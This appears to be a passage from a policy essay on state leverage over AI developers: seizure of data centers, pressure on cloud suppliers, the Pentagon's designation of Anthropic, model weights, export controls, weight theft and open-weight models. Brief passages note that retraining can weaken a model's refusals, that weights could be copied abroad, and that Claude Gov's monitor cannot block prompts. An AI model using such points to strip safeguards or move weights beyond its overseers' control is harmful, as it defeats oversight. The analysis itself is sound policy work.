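The split has been expensive for both sides. Evertiq's *Nexperia books $1.18bn in one-off losses after losing control of Chinese units* (2026) reports that Nexperia lost control of five Chinese subsidiaries and recorded one-off losses of $1.18 billion, more than half its 2025 revenue. Wingtech wrote down its stake and lost $1.3 billion that year. In March 2026 the Dutch headquarters disabled the computer accounts of everyone at the Chinese operations, according to Tom's Hardware's *Wingtech posts $1.3 billion loss and faces Shanghai delisting*.

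Nexperia's Chinese half survived 330 days of disruption to its supply of foreign wafers. DIGITIMES's *Nexperia China rebuilds 12-inch local supply chain after 330 days* (2026) reports that by August it said it had built a complete supply chain inside China for two types of product. The legal dispute continues. A Chinese court froze $318 million of assets belonging to Nexperia and another Dutch firm, and a Dutch court ordered Wingtech to withdraw some of its Chinese claims. Global Times' *Wingtech to appeal Dutch court's provisional ruling on Nexperia dispute* (2026), from Chinese state media, quotes Wingtech as saying the Dutch ruling has no legal effect in China. Nexperia's interim chief executive said in November that the two halves could still reunite.

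A data center is safer to seize than Nexperia was in one respect. A model's answers don't have to pass through a factory in another country, so no foreign government can stop 70% of the output with an export ban. But a developer or cloud provider could lock a seized site out of its systems, as Nexperia's headquarters did to the Chinese offices. The Chinese staff recovered because they already knew how to make the company's products, which change little from year to year. A state that seized a data center would have to train a new leading model to keep up, and very few organizations can do that.

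### Drones over the Gulf

An enemy at war can destroy a data center. In early March 2026, after the United States and Israel attacked Iran, Iranian drones hit two Amazon data centers in the UAE. Kahn (2026), in *Iran's attacks on Amazon data centers in UAE, Bahrain*, counts a third in Bahrain among the sites struck, but Amazon said that drone landed nearby and damaged the facility from outside. Amazon warned that recovery would be "prolonged" (Bloomberg, *Drone Strikes Damage Amazon Data Centers in the UAE and Bahrain*, 2026). The company had reason to play down the damage, so its account is good evidence that a few drones can put a data center out of action.

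These were ordinary cloud data centers, and nothing suggests that a leading developer was training models there. The outages affected banking and payments. A host state that closes a shared site to punish one AI developer could do the same harm to its own banks. It could more easily close a site like New Carlisle, which a single developer uses, without hurting anyone else.

### The threat and the act

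Because a state gains so little from seizing a data center, the threat of seizure is more useful than seizure itself. In a hypothetical case, a data center is worth 40 to a developer, and the host state wants a change to the model that would cost the developer 3. If the developer thinks refusing carries a 10% chance of seizure, it expects to lose 4 by refusing, so it should concede.

Suppose a state that seized a data center would gain hardware worth 15 but lose 20 in future investment. The seizure would leave the state 5 worse off, so a developer that knew this might ignore a threat to seize it. The threat works best when the developer cannot be sure that the state will act in its own interest, for example because a minister has publicly vowed to carry it out. Once the state carries out the threat, it has nothing left to threaten that developer with, and every other developer has a reason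 to build elsewhere.

The threat also grows as a data center is built. Before construction, governments compete for the project and the company can choose among them. Afterwards, the company has spent its money and cannot move the site. The economist Raymond Vernon called this the "obsolescing bargain" in 1971, with mines and oilfields among his main examples. The UAE, for example, will have more power over OpenAI once the Abu Dhabi site is finished and full of chips. Companies can protect themselves by building in stages. Epoch AI expects the cost of Amazon's New Carlisle site to reach $72.9 billion in 2028, and Amazon could still cancel the nearly half of that investment it has yet to make.

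No government appears to have seized a leading developer's data center so far. We can infer little from this about the strength of the threat, because a government doesn't need to seize a data center if the threat alone makes the developer comply.

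## Can a state reach a developer through its cloud providers and chip suppliers?

A state that seizes a data center gets machines that soon become outdated. It can disrupt a developer more easily by ordering the data center's operator to stop serving that developer. States have already put pressure on platforms through other companies. Brazil's Supreme Court froze Starlink's accounts to collect X's fines, and the US Congress wrote its TikTok law to target the companies that distribute the app and store its data.

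### The law on TikTok

The Protecting Americans from Foreign Adversary Controlled Applications Act of April 2024 gave the Chinese company ByteDance until January 19, 2025, to sell TikTok's American business. After that date, app stores could not legally distribute or update TikTok in the United States, nor could hosting companies support it. Users faced no penalty, but a company that broke the law could be fined up to $5,000 for each American who used the app as a result. TikTok had about 170 million American users, so a single intermediary could in theory owe $850 billion, more than twice Apple's annual sales.

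The Supreme Court upheld the law on January 17, 2025. President Biden, who had three days left in office, said he would leave enforcement to Donald Trump. TikTok wanted a firmer promise for its service providers and, when it got none, shut down its US service late on January 18. Apple and Google removed the app from their US stores. The next day Trump promised on social media not to punish companies that kept TikTok running, and the service came back within hours.

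TikTok's hosting partners, including Oracle and Akamai, relied on a promise from Donald Trump before he became president. Apple and Google waited until February 13 to return the app to their stores, after the Justice Department had given them written assurances. All of these companies faced the same law, but Oracle had more reason to take the risk because TikTok was one of its major customers, while for Apple it was one of a huge number of apps.

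Trump postponed enforcement for a year. On January 22, 2026, ByteDance completed a deal that put TikTok's US business into a joint venture. Oracle, the investment firm Silver Lake and the Emirati investor MGX each own 15%, and ByteDance kept just under 20%. The government obtained a sale without fining anyone. The threat of fines remained while Trump declined to enforce the law, because a later administration could have tried to collect penalties for those months.

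### What Anthropic's suppliers provide

TikTok relied on app stores to reach users and on hosting companies for fairly ordinary servers. An AI developer depends on its suppliers for scarce chips, which it needs both to train its next model and to answer every customer's question. Amazon, Google and Microsoft also sell access to Claude to their own cloud customers, so for Anthropic they are both hosting companies and something like app stores.

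Anthropic's securities filings show how much it depends on its cloud providers and chip suppliers. Rijo (2026) reports in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* that on November 2 the company disclosed about $895.4 billion in purchase commitments and leases, nearly all for compute and infrastructure. A filing eight days later raised the total to $900.9 billion, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026). Sean (2026) calculates in *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds* that compute and infrastructure cost Anthropic about 58 cents of every dollar of revenue in the third quarter.

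Sean also lists the minimum amounts that Anthropic owes the three big cloud providers whether or not it uses the capacity. *Anthropic and SpaceX* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) describes a different kind of contract with SpaceX, which rents out Nvidia chips.

| Supplier | Commitment | Runs until | Who can end it | Other ties to Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google | At least $121.3 billion | July 2033 | Anthropic pays the difference if it spends less | Investor, competitor, customer, sells Claude |
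| Amazon | At least $110.0 billion | April 2036 | Anthropic, only if Amazon seriously breaches the contract | Investor, competitor, customer, sells Claude |
| Microsoft | At least $44.9 billion | June 2033 | Anthropic, if Microsoft breaches or for capacity not yet delivered | Investor, competitor, customer, sells Claude |
| SpaceX | Up to $120.5 billion | 2029 | Either side, on 90 days' notice from early 2027 | Competitor through its AI subsidiary |

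Forlini reports that Anthropic's software can run on chips from Amazon, Google, Nvidia and AMD, so if Amazon stopped serving it, Anthropic could shift some of its work to Google. But no provider keeps enough idle capacity to take all of that work.

Having several suppliers protects Anthropic better against any one of them than against the US government. All four chip designers and all four companies in the table are American, so a single order from Washington could reach them all. Other states have much less power over these suppliers. A Brazilian court could order Amazon's Brazilian subsidiary to stop selling Claude in Brazil, but it has no obvious way to close Amazon's data center in Indiana.

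A state can also hurt a developer faster through its cloud providers than through its chip suppliers. A cloud provider can cut off a customer the same day, but a refusal to sell by Nvidia or by Broadcom, which supplies Google's chips, would take months to hurt Anthropic, as an export control would.

### The ban on dealing with Anthropic

On February 27, 2026, Pete Hegseth tried to use this kind of pressure. When he announced Anthropic's supply-chain designation on X, he wrote that, effective immediately, no contractor, supplier or partner of the US military "may conduct any commercial activity with Anthropic".

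Amazon, Google and Microsoft are military contractors. Since 2022 they and Oracle have shared a Pentagon cloud contract worth up to $9 billion. Nvidia's chips are in so many military systems that the post's phrase "supplier, or partner" probably covered it too. If these companies had obeyed the post literally, the three cloud providers would have stopped renting computers to Anthropic and selling Claude, Nvidia would have stopped supplying Anthropic, and none of them could have invested further in it. Claude would have gone offline for nearly everyone, including customers with no connection to the military.

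The ban also contradicted the rest of the post, in which Hegseth told Anthropic to keep serving the Pentagon for up to six months. The partners that delivered Claude to the Pentagon were military contractors, so they could not have kept delivering it without breaking the ban. This suggests that Hegseth wrote the ban to frighten companies away from Anthropic without working out what full compliance would involve.

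None of the four companies broke with Anthropic. After the Pentagon sent its formal and much narrower designation letter in early March, Microsoft said its lawyers had concluded that it could keep offering Claude to every customer except the Pentagon. Google and Amazon also kept Claude available for work unrelated to defense. Microsoft also filed a brief supporting Anthropic's lawsuit. Nvidia does not sell Claude, so it had less to decide in public, but it remained an investor.

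The suppliers then increased their dealings with Anthropic. Google signed its large hosting contract in March, although it may have waited until Judge Rita Lin suspended the ban on March 26. Amazon signed its own in April and invested another $5 billion that month, according to *Anthropic IPO Preview*. In May SpaceX, which launches the Pentagon's satellites, agreed to rent computing capacity to Anthropic for nearly $45 billion over three years, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic to Pay SpaceX Nearly $45 Billion for Computing Deal* (2026).

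### Why the court rejected the ban

Lin called the ban a "secondary boycott", meaning pressure on one company through the others that deal with it. The law behind Hegseth's first designation lets the Pentagon keep a risky supplier out of sensitive national security systems, but not tell contractors whom they may deal with in the rest of their business. The government conceded that Hegseth had no such power, but argued that the court should therefore assume he had not meant what he wrote.

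Lin did not accept that, because Hegseth had written in unqualified terms and never withdrew the ban. At a hearing in March, the government's lawyer had refused to agree to an injunction against it and said the Pentagon would "take action as needed". Lin also pointed out that the Pentagon has wide freedom to choose its contractors, so it could enforce the ban without any formal step by giving no new contracts to companies that ignored it.

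That last point also limits what her ruling can achieve. A court can cancel a published ban, but it can't easily establish that a cloud provider lost its next contract for keeping Anthropic as a customer.

In *National Rifle Association v. Vullo* (2024), the Supreme Court allowed the gun-rights group to sue a New York official who had allegedly pressed insurers and banks to drop it because of its views. Lin cited the case in her ruling on free speech. *Vullo* gives a developer some protection if officials punish its speech by pressuring its suppliers. It would be less useful against a law like the one on TikTok, which the Court upheld because Congress had acted on a security concern about foreign control. Congress would need a different justification for a law against an American developer, and nobody has tested one.

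The Pentagon's second designation, which the D.C. Circuit upheld in September, is narrower than Hegseth's ban. TechNet's *Consent Amici Curiae Brief of Industry Trade Associations in Support of Petitioner* (2026) explains that such a designation covers anything a contractor uses to perform the contract in question under the purchasing rules. Amazon therefore cannot use Claude in its work for the Pentagon, but it can still rent computers to Anthropic, because it uses no Anthropic product in doing so. The surviving designation reduces Anthropic's sales but not its supply of compute.

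### When a supplier restricts a state

Suppliers can also withhold services from a government. In August 2025 the Guardian and two Israeli outlets reported that Unit 8200, an Israeli military intelligence unit, was storing huge numbers of recorded Palestinian phone calls on Microsoft's cloud servers in Europe. Microsoft's terms forbid using its technology for mass surveillance of civilians. The company hired outside lawyers to investigate, and on September 25 announced that it had switched off some cloud storage and AI services for a unit of Israel's defense ministry.

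Microsoft disabled the services without an order from a court or its home government. It faced protests from its employees, and its president credited the Guardian's reporting with drawing attention to the problem. Microsoft could disable the services because it ran the machines, whereas Anthropic had only a contract to keep the Pentagon from using Claude for mass surveillance.

Microsoft's restriction was narrow and probably did limited damage. The company kept its other contracts with the Israeli military, including those for cybersecurity. The Guardian reported that Unit 8200 had moved its recordings off Microsoft's servers within days of the first article and planned to use Amazon's cloud instead. Storage is easy to buy from another provider, but a unit that had built its work around a particular AI model would have needed longer to replace it.

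Israel also had less leverage over Microsoft than the United States does. It is a much smaller customer and could not have designated Microsoft a risk to American security. If Microsoft had cut off a US intelligence unit in the same way, the United States might have treated it as it treated Anthropic. The episode still gives governments a reason to distrust foreign cloud providers, and developers have the same reason, because a provider that can cut off an intelligence unit under its own terms can do the same to any other customer.

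### What suppliers stand to lose

Anthropic's best protection is that its suppliers would lose money without it. By Sean's arithmetic, Anthropic's minimum payments to Google, Amazon and Microsoft average about $34 billion a year. By comparison, the Pentagon's cloud contract is worth at most $9 billion across four companies and several years. Anthropic's commitments to Amazon alone equal about 19% of all the future revenue that Amazon's cloud customers have promised.

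Much of this protection is recent. When Hegseth announced the ban, Microsoft already had a $30 billion commitment from November 2025, but Google and Amazon had not yet signed their large contracts of March and April. Those later contracts therefore can't explain the suppliers' loyalty in March, but they would make a similar ban more expensive for the suppliers today.

Anthropic's suppliers also own part of it. Fortune (2026) names Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Nvidia among its backers and reports that its valuation had reached $965 billion. Amazon has capped its stake at 12%, according to *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (Rijo, 2026). A 12% stake would be worth about $116 billion at that valuation, and it would lose much of that value if Anthropic lost its computers.

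A government might try to use suppliers' stakes in Anthropic to change the company's policies, but Anthropic's share structure makes that difficult. According to Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), its strategic business partners are the main holders of a class of shares that generally has no vote. Amazon therefore could not vote out Anthropic's directors, though a government could still press it to stop selling Anthropic computing capacity.

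Anthropic may be more vulnerable through its need for its suppliers' money. Rijo reports that Google can tie $30 billion of funding to revenue targets, and that Anthropic can pay rent on chips with up to $42 billion of notes issued to Broadcom. If a government took Claude off the market long enough to cut revenue, Google might be entitled to withhold funds just when Anthropic needed them. Anthropic depends less on such money since it raised $81.3 billion in its share sale, which CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026) calls a record.

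Suppliers may also have reasons to drop Anthropic as a customer. Google competes directly with Claude and would win customers if Claude disappeared, and Amazon's researchers produced the findings that led to the June order. The government can also reward or punish these companies in ways besides military contracts. For example, it is suing Google and Amazon over their market power, and it decides how many chips Nvidia may sell to China.

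Long contracts protect the developer less than their size suggests. The cancellation terms in the filings mainly stop Anthropic from leaving, and Amazon probably has not promised to keep serving a customer in defiance of a government order. Many of the deals are also less firm than the headline total implies. *Anthropic, Amended* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) counts $213.8 billion of commitments that either side can end or that depend on someone else's financing, buildings or approvals.

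### Compliance before any legal duty

The companies that backed away from Anthropic in March 2026 were mostly businesses that used Claude, not Anthropic's suppliers. According to Lin, defense contractors that had built Claude into their products began to reconsider, and many looked for a way to stop using it. Several law firms told clients that military contractors might do best to reassess their relationship with Anthropic. One partner with a multimillion-dollar contract switched to a rival's model for its work with the Food and Drug Administration, although Trump's order to all agencies probably explains that better than the ban on military contractors does.

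In April, four trade associations described "contracts terminated, partnerships frozen" in the brief that TechNet filed. Their members had spent weeks trying to work out from social media posts and changing official statements whether they had to rebuild what they sold to the government. These companies have a strong interest in easier rules, but Lin's findings broadly support the associations' account.

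A hypothetical example shows why contractors left and cloud providers stayed. Suppose a cloud provider earns 10 a year from the developer and sees a 20% chance that the government will punish it for continuing, at a cost of 30. Its expected loss is 6, which is less than it earns, so it continues. A contractor gains only 1 by using the developer's model instead of the next best one. Even if it sees a 5% chance of the same punishment, its expected loss is 1.5, which is more than it gains, so it should switch. The government can produce this result without legal power if contractors believe its threat.

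Large suppliers also give way when they have little at stake. In December 2010 Amazon stopped hosting WikiLeaks, which was publishing secret US diplomatic cables, a day after a senator's staff asked about the hosting. No court or agency had ordered it to. Amazon said WikiLeaks had broken its terms of service and denied that the government had influenced the decision, but WikiLeaks was too small a customer to be worth a fight. Nvidia was similarly cautious when it reportedly held back servers from Southeast Asia after the November 2026 rule on rented chips.

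Most AI developers are closer to WikiLeaks' position than to Anthropic's. A start-up that rents a few thousand chips brings Amazon negligible revenue, and Amazon has no stake in most such companies. If officials signaled disapproval of the start-up, a cloud provider could decline to renew the start-up's contract and give a commercial reason.

Even Anthropic has one supplier, SpaceX, that could leave without breaking a contract. In May Elon Musk described SpaceX's first deal with Anthropic as a 180-day lease with 90 days' notice on both sides, and said SpaceX had asked for the short term. Cape Fear Advisors report that the later agreements cost about $3.1 billion a month at full delivery, nearly as much as Anthropic's total monthly compute bill in the third quarter. Either side can give notice on the first agreement from January 2027 and on the second from March.

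SpaceX has a strong reason to keep supplying Anthropic, its largest customer. But it depends heavily on government contracts, and its AI subsidiary competes with Anthropic. If officials privately asked SpaceX to stop, it could end the agreement by giving notice, and Anthropic would have no breach of contract or published order to challenge in court. Anthropic would then have to replace the capacity within about three months, before much of the longer-term capacity it has ordered is due to arrive.

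## Who holds the advantage when model weights can be copied or withheld?

If SpaceX stopped renting computers to Anthropic, Anthropic would lose capacity but not Claude, because it could load the same weights onto other machines. Past platform disputes suggest that a company can leave one country and keep its product running elsewhere, as X did when Brazil blocked it. Leaving should be even easier for an AI developer, because its main product is a file it can copy.

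That file is small by the standards of a data center. Leading developers rarely say how large their models are, but some models have about a trillion parameters, the individual numbers that make up the weights. At one byte per parameter, the file is one terabyte. A one-gigabit-per-second connection would send it in about 2.2 hours, and a connection ten times as fast would take about 13 minutes. It would also fit on a pocket-sized portable drive.

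In disputes with host states, the expectation holds at least as well for AI developers as for platforms. When OpenAI blocked Italian users in 2023, it didn't have to change ChatGPT for anyone else, and it left nothing in Italy that the government could use. The expectation fails when the host state already has a copy of the weights, either in a local data center or because the developer delivered them. In a dispute with its home state, a developer gains much less from being able to copy its weights, because that state can still act against the company and its staff.

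### What else does a copy need?

Running one copy of a model takes little hardware. Eight Nvidia H200 chips fit in a single server and together have 1,128 gigabytes of memory, just enough for a one-terabyte model and some of the conversations it is processing. That server could handle a small office's questions. A government would need many such servers for its whole civil service, and it might need a data center the size of Colossus to train a successor model.

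It would also need engineers, because the file does not include the software that divides the work among chips or the tools that let a model search documents and run programs. Engineers can rebuild these, but few people know how to do it well for a leading model.

A copy of the weights also lacks the training data. To produce the weights, a developer collects and cleans huge amounts of text, pays experts to write and grade examples, and keeps records of which training methods failed. Nobody can fully recover the data or the records from the weights, so someone who has only the weights has little of what is needed to make the next model.

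### Three ways to supply a model

How much power a developer keeps over its model depends on who runs it.

| | API access | Weights delivered to a government | Published weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who runs the model | The developer | The government or its contractor | Anyone with the hardware |
| Can the developer shut it down? | Yes, at once | No | No |
| Can the developer see its use? | Usually | Not in the Pentagon's case | No |
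| Can the developer change it? | Yes, at any time | Only by supplying a new model | Only by publishing a new one, which users may ignore |
| What can an order to the developer stop? | All use | Future versions | Future versions |

When a government uses a model through an API, the developer can cut it off within minutes. The developer's home state can also order the developer to end access for everyone. When Lutnick restricted Fable 5, friendly foreign governments lost access along with everyone else.

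The Pentagon had the second arrangement. The order of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California describes it, using evidence from Anthropic that the government did not rebut. Once Anthropic had provided the model to the Pentagon or a main contractor, it could not "access, alter, or shut down" the model or see what anyone typed into it. Claude Gov, the version for national security users, has a monitor that gives each prompt a risk score, but Anthropic cannot see the scores and the monitor cannot block anything.

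A delivered model also stays the same. It can't degrade by itself, and Anthropic can't send it a small update as a software company would, but has to train a new model to replace it. The Pentagon and its cloud providers test the new model before anyone uses it, comparing its answers to realistic work prompts with those of earlier models and of people. The results stay valid for as long as the Pentagon keeps the model, unlike results for a model behind an API.

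The drawback is that a delivered model also keeps any flaws it has. Anthropic could add a new classifier to Fable 5 within weeks of learning about the jailbreak, because it ran the model itself. If someone found a similar weakness in a delivered model, the Pentagon would have to add its own protection or wait for the next version.

Once a developer delivers the weights to the government, it can no longer threaten a sudden cutoff, but it keeps some legal rights. A contract can end the government's permission to use the model, even though the file still works. Enforcing that termination against the United States would be difficult because a copyright owner can generally sue the federal government only for money, not for an order to stop, and the courts have not settled whether copyright protects weights.

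A developer that publishes its model's weights gives up even this much control. It can take its own copy offline, but neither it nor its home state can delete the copies other people have downloaded. An order like Lutnick's would therefore have achieved very little if Anthropic had published Fable 5's weights on June 9.

### How the advantage shifts over time

A government that has a copy of the model's weights is in the stronger position just after a break with the developer, because it keeps the model and the developer loses the income. The developer's position improves later, when it has a better model to withhold.

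In a hypothetical case, a government gets 100 a year in value from a developer's newest model and pays 40 a year for it. After a dispute, the government stops paying and the developer supplies nothing more. If the government has the weights, its copy is worth 100 in the first year and half as much in each later year, because rivals and adversaries are using better models.

| Year after the break | Government's loss under API access | Government's loss with delivered weights | Developer's loss |
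|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60 | None (it saves 40) | 40 |
| 2 | 60 | 10 | 40 |
| 3 | 60 | 35 | 40 |
| 4 | 60 | 48 | 40 |

If the government uses the model through an API, it loses more than the developer from the start. If it holds a copy of the weights, the developer loses more for the first three years, and the government loses more from the fourth. If the government's copy lost three quarters of its value each year instead of half, the government would lose more from the third year. Faster progress in AI therefore strengthens a developer that can withhold its next model.

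How quickly a model loses value depends on the work it does. A model that summarizes personnel files may be nearly as useful after three years as when it was new, but one that defends computer networks loses value quickly because attackers get newer models too. Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026) reports that in May the administration was defending its designation of Anthropic in court while working out how it could adopt Mythos against cyber threats. The Pentagon could keep running its old Claude models without Anthropic's permission, but it couldn't get Mythos without Anthropic.

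A rival supplier weakens this threat. If the government in the invented case can buy a model worth 80 for the same price, 40, it loses at most 20 a year, half of what the developer loses. The Pentagon was in roughly this position once it had a contract with OpenAI. The Pentagon also had time to switch, because Anthropic could not have turned off the delivered copies of Claude during the six-month phase-out. Trump's threat to punish Anthropic if it was unhelpful in those months must therefore have been about technical help, or about agencies that used Claude in other ways.

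A government can also try to slow the decline by improving its copy. Business Law Today's *When Deft Hands Are Needed* (2026) argues that the Pentagon needs AI systems it can have modified and upgraded, not just ones that meet its needs when it buys them. A contract could give the Pentagon the right to train a delivered model further on its own data. That might keep the model up to date on particular subjects, but the model probably wouldn't match a new one that the developer had trained with several times as much compute.

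### Restrictions that remain in the weights

Anthropic restricts Claude in three ways, and delivering the weights affects each differently. The usage policy remains only as a contractual promise. The safeguards that monitor conversations and intervene have no equivalent in Claude Gov, whose monitoring system only records them. The effects of training stay in the weights wherever they are sent.

Training adjusts a model's weights until it tends to refuse certain requests. This tendency is spread across many weights that also affect the model's other behavior, so there is no list of forbidden subjects for a new owner to find and delete. The D.C. Circuit gives the example of biological, chemical, nuclear and radiological weapons, which Anthropic has trained Claude not to help make. Anthropic also trains Claude to follow a "constitution", a document of general principles such as respect for privacy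 and political freedom.

General principles are harder for a buyer to check than specific bans. An officer can ask a model about nerve gas and see whether it refuses, but can less easily predict how a model that has learned to respect privacy will treat an unusual but lawful surveillance task. At the hearing in May, Judge Katsas worried that Claude was "still unpredictable", as quoted in Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*.

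Someone with a model's weights can retrain it to weaken its refusals, and researchers have done this with open-weight models. But a government would need direct access to the weights, engineers who could retrain the model without damaging its other abilities, and probably the developer's permission. For most agencies, it would be simpler to ask the developer for a version that refuses less. Anthropic already tailors Claude Gov to national security work, so it may accept some requests that the commercial version refuses.

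Before the hearing, the D.C. Circuit asked the two sides whether Anthropic could affect its models before or after delivering them. The law firm Jones Walker noted that Judge Lin had already found that Anthropic could not alter a delivered model, and predicted that the technical case for the designation would fail if the appeals judges agreed. That prediction was wrong because the majority focused on what Anthropic does before delivery, when it trains each new version.

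In May the Pentagon was still arguing that Anthropic might "pull the plug" at any time, in Axios's words. By August, according to Lin, the government had backed away from the claim that Anthropic had a hidden way into deployed models. Anthropic could not shut off the models the Pentagon already had, though it could refuse to supply the next one.

Because a delivered model doesn't change, the Pentagon could in principle have tested Claude for each intended use and kept it where it performed well. The D.C. Circuit majority held that Hegseth did not have to run those tests. Bot Mutiny quotes the majority's view that he could choose "a clean break" over the delay, expense and uncertainty of examining every use by every contractor. The ruling therefore leaves a developer with little protection even when its delivered model has passed every test, because the government can exclude the developer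 over versions it hasn't trained yet.

### Export controls on weights

A developer that wants to deliver weights abroad may need its home state's permission. In January 2025 the outgoing Biden administration added such a requirement to US export regulations through the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide system that also capped chip sales (Bureau of Industry and Security, *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion*, 2025). Covington's *U.S. Department of Commerce Establishes Export Control Framework* (2025) describes it as a worldwide licence requirement for the non-public weights of certain advanced models. The requirement applied to models trained with at least 10²⁶ calculations, a level few if any had reached at the time.

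The rule did not cover published weights, because a licence can't stop people from getting a file that anyone can download. It also left out closed models less powerful than the best open-weight model, so it would have covered less as open-weight models improved.

*BIS Announces New Regulatory Framework for AI*, a summary of the rule, describes an exception that let developers send controlled weights to companies based in allied and partner countries, subject to some restrictions. A developer could therefore have sent its weights to a Canadian company without applying for a licence, but would have had to apply for one to send them to an Indian company.

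No developer ever had to comply with the rule. It took effect on January 13, 2025, but Faegre Drinker's *U.S. Department of Commerce Issues Interim Final Rule* (2025) gives May 15 as the compliance date, and the Trump administration announced on May 13 that it would not enforce the rule.

Commerce can still control one company's weights by letter. Mayer Brown notes that the June order required a licence to export Mythos 5 or Fable 5, or to transfer either model between or within foreign countries. If Commerce has the power to control weights at all, it could show much more easily that sending them to a computer in London is an export than that providing API access is one.

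### China and TikTok's algorithm

The nearest platform precedent is China's control over the algorithm that chooses which videos TikTok users see. In August 2020, President Trump ordered ByteDance to sell TikTok's American business. Two weeks later, China began requiring companies to get a licence to export "personalized information push" technology based on data analysis. ByteDance said it would comply, which meant it needed Beijing's approval to transfer the algorithm to an American buyer.

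The 2020 sale never went through, and China's export control mattered again after Congress passed its own law in 2024. TikTok told a US court that the Chinese government had made clear it would not permit a sale of the recommendation engine. In September 2025, Chinese officials said the two countries had agreed on a framework that included licensing the algorithm. The joint venture that took over in January 2026 says it will retrain the algorithm on American users' data and keep it in Oracle's cloud.

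China used its export control on TikTok's algorithm to join a negotiation between ByteDance and the United States. The control may also have strengthened ByteDance's position, as a public vow can, because the company could truthfully say it was not free to concede. But it probably lowered the price ByteDance could get for TikTok, since buyers would have paid more with the algorithm included. Some investors were prepared to buy the business without the algorithm because TikTok's name and American users were valuable on their own.

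An AI developer in a similar position would have less to sell without its weights. Its home state therefore has even more reason to control them, and the developer has more to gain from a rule it can cite when it refuses to hand them over. If Brazil demanded a copy of Claude's weights as a condition of operating there, Anthropic could have replied under the Diffusion Rule that US law required a licence. Since the Commerce Department abandoned the rule, Anthropic would have to present the refusal as its own decision or ask the US government for an order.

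### Could a developer take its weights abroad?

A government can't count on physically keeping model weights inside the country. Anthropic had roughly 90 minutes to comply with the June order, too little time to send a terabyte abroad over a one-gigabit connection. But data centers have much faster connections, and a developer that expected trouble could have stored a copy in another country months earlier.

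The order bound Anthropic wherever its servers were, so serving Fable 5 from a copy stored in Toronto would have violated it just as serving the model from Indiana would have. Willful violations of US export law carry up to 20 years in prison, and most of the people who would face that risk live in the United States.

To escape US jurisdiction, a developer would have to move the rest of the company as well as the weights. It would need to incorporate abroad, get the consent of its board and probably its shareholders, and find hundreds of researchers willing to emigrate. Anthropic, for example, would still be bound by its huge commitments to suppliers, and many of the machines it rents are in the United States. The new company would also lose its American customers if Washington banned its products.

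The company would then need chips, which Commerce could withhold by putting it on the Entity List, as it did with Megaspeed. The company might still run its old model on chips already abroad, if it could find an operator willing to defy Washington. But without new chips it could not keep training new models for long, so it would be left with an aging model, like a government that had only an old copy delivered to it.

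Home states also scrutinize companies that have already left. Manus, an AI start-up with Chinese founders, moved its headquarters to Singapore in 2025, and Meta agreed to buy it that December. Within weeks China's commerce ministry said it would examine whether the deal complied with Chinese rules on exporting technology. Manus built its product largely on other companies' models, so it had less to move than a leading developer would, but moving still did not free it from Chinese oversight.

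A copy of the weights held abroad could get a developer slightly better terms if its home government believed the developer might use it. But a secret copy gives no leverage, and a government that discovered one would have a new reason to distrust the company. A developer that wants more independence would do better to build foreign offices and computing capacity openly, years before a dispute, though the new host government could also make demands.

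### If a state steals the weights

A state that steals a model's weights has a better alternative to buying access. In the invented tax-office case from the beginning, the developer received 65 out of 100 when the government's only alternative was old software worth 10. A stolen copy worth 40 would cut the developer's share to 50, just as a rival's substitute did.

The effect fades unless the state steals again. If the copy is worth 20 a year later, the developer's share recovers to 60. Once the copy is worth no more than the government's old software, the share returns to 65. A state short of chips gains less from the start. A Chinese agency, for example, would have to run a stolen model on the same limited supply of chips that DeepSeek and Alibaba have complained about.

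The state can use its copy to bargain without admitting the theft. It can offer less and walk away if the developer refuses, and the developer may not understand why the offer has dropped. If the state passes the copy to companies that sell access more cheaply, the developer's other business also suffers. In the invented case, if that cut the developer's outside option from 40 to 20 while the copy was still worth 40 to the government, the developer's share would fall to 40.

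The theft would also make the developer want its home government's intelligence agencies to help protect the next model, and it would give that government a good reason to ask for more control over who can use the weights and where the developer stores them.

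## Do open-weight models weaken a leading developer's bargaining position?

Open-weight models let a government offer a leading developer less money, much as stealing the developer's weights would, but without breaking the law. Any government can download the files, run them on its own machines and stop negotiating. How much this weakens a company such as Anthropic depends on how closely the free model matches the paid one at the task the government wants done.

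### A free model in the formula

In the invented tax-office case, an agreement was worth 100, the company could earn 40 elsewhere, and the government had only old software worth 10. The company's share was 65. Suppose the government can now download an open-weight model that is worth 70 to it for summarizing tax files. The chips and staff to run it cost 15, so the government's outside option rises to 55:

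company's share = 40 + (100 − 40 − 55) / 2 = 42.5

If the government wants to defend its networks against hackers, the same download may be worth only 30, because some attackers have better models. After the same running costs, the government's outside option is 15 and the company gets 62.5. If chips and staff would cost the government 60, it gains nothing from the download for either job, so the company still gets 65.

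The company's other customers can download the model too. If that cuts what the company can earn elsewhere from 40 to 30, its share for the file-summarizing work falls again, from 42.5 to 37.5.

Leading developers can partly offset competition from open models by moving on to harder work. Interconnects, a newsletter about open models, observes that costs fall steeply once an open model can do a task, while the best closed models keep making more valuable tasks possible. A leading developer's leverage should therefore be greatest over the newest tasks and shrink as open models become able to do them.

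### How far behind are they?

*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures the gap between open-weight and closed models in days, using an index that puts models from different years on one scale. On December 3, 2026, the best closed model, Claude Fable 5.2, scored 368. The best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Chinese developer Moonshot, scored 337, which a closed model first reached 93 days earlier. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, scored 323 and was 177 days behind.

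Fable 5, which the Commerce Department took off the market in June, was the first closed model to reach Ergo's score. Kimi K3.1 Pro's weights became public on November 4, less than five months after the order, so anyone could download a model with a higher overall score than Fable 5.

These lags grow daily until the next open release. Kimi K3.1 Pro was only 64 days behind when its weights came out. Averages are steadier, and Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* put the average lag at about three months in October 2025 and four months in May 2026. These figures all compare public models, so the gap is wider for a government that gets early access to closed models.

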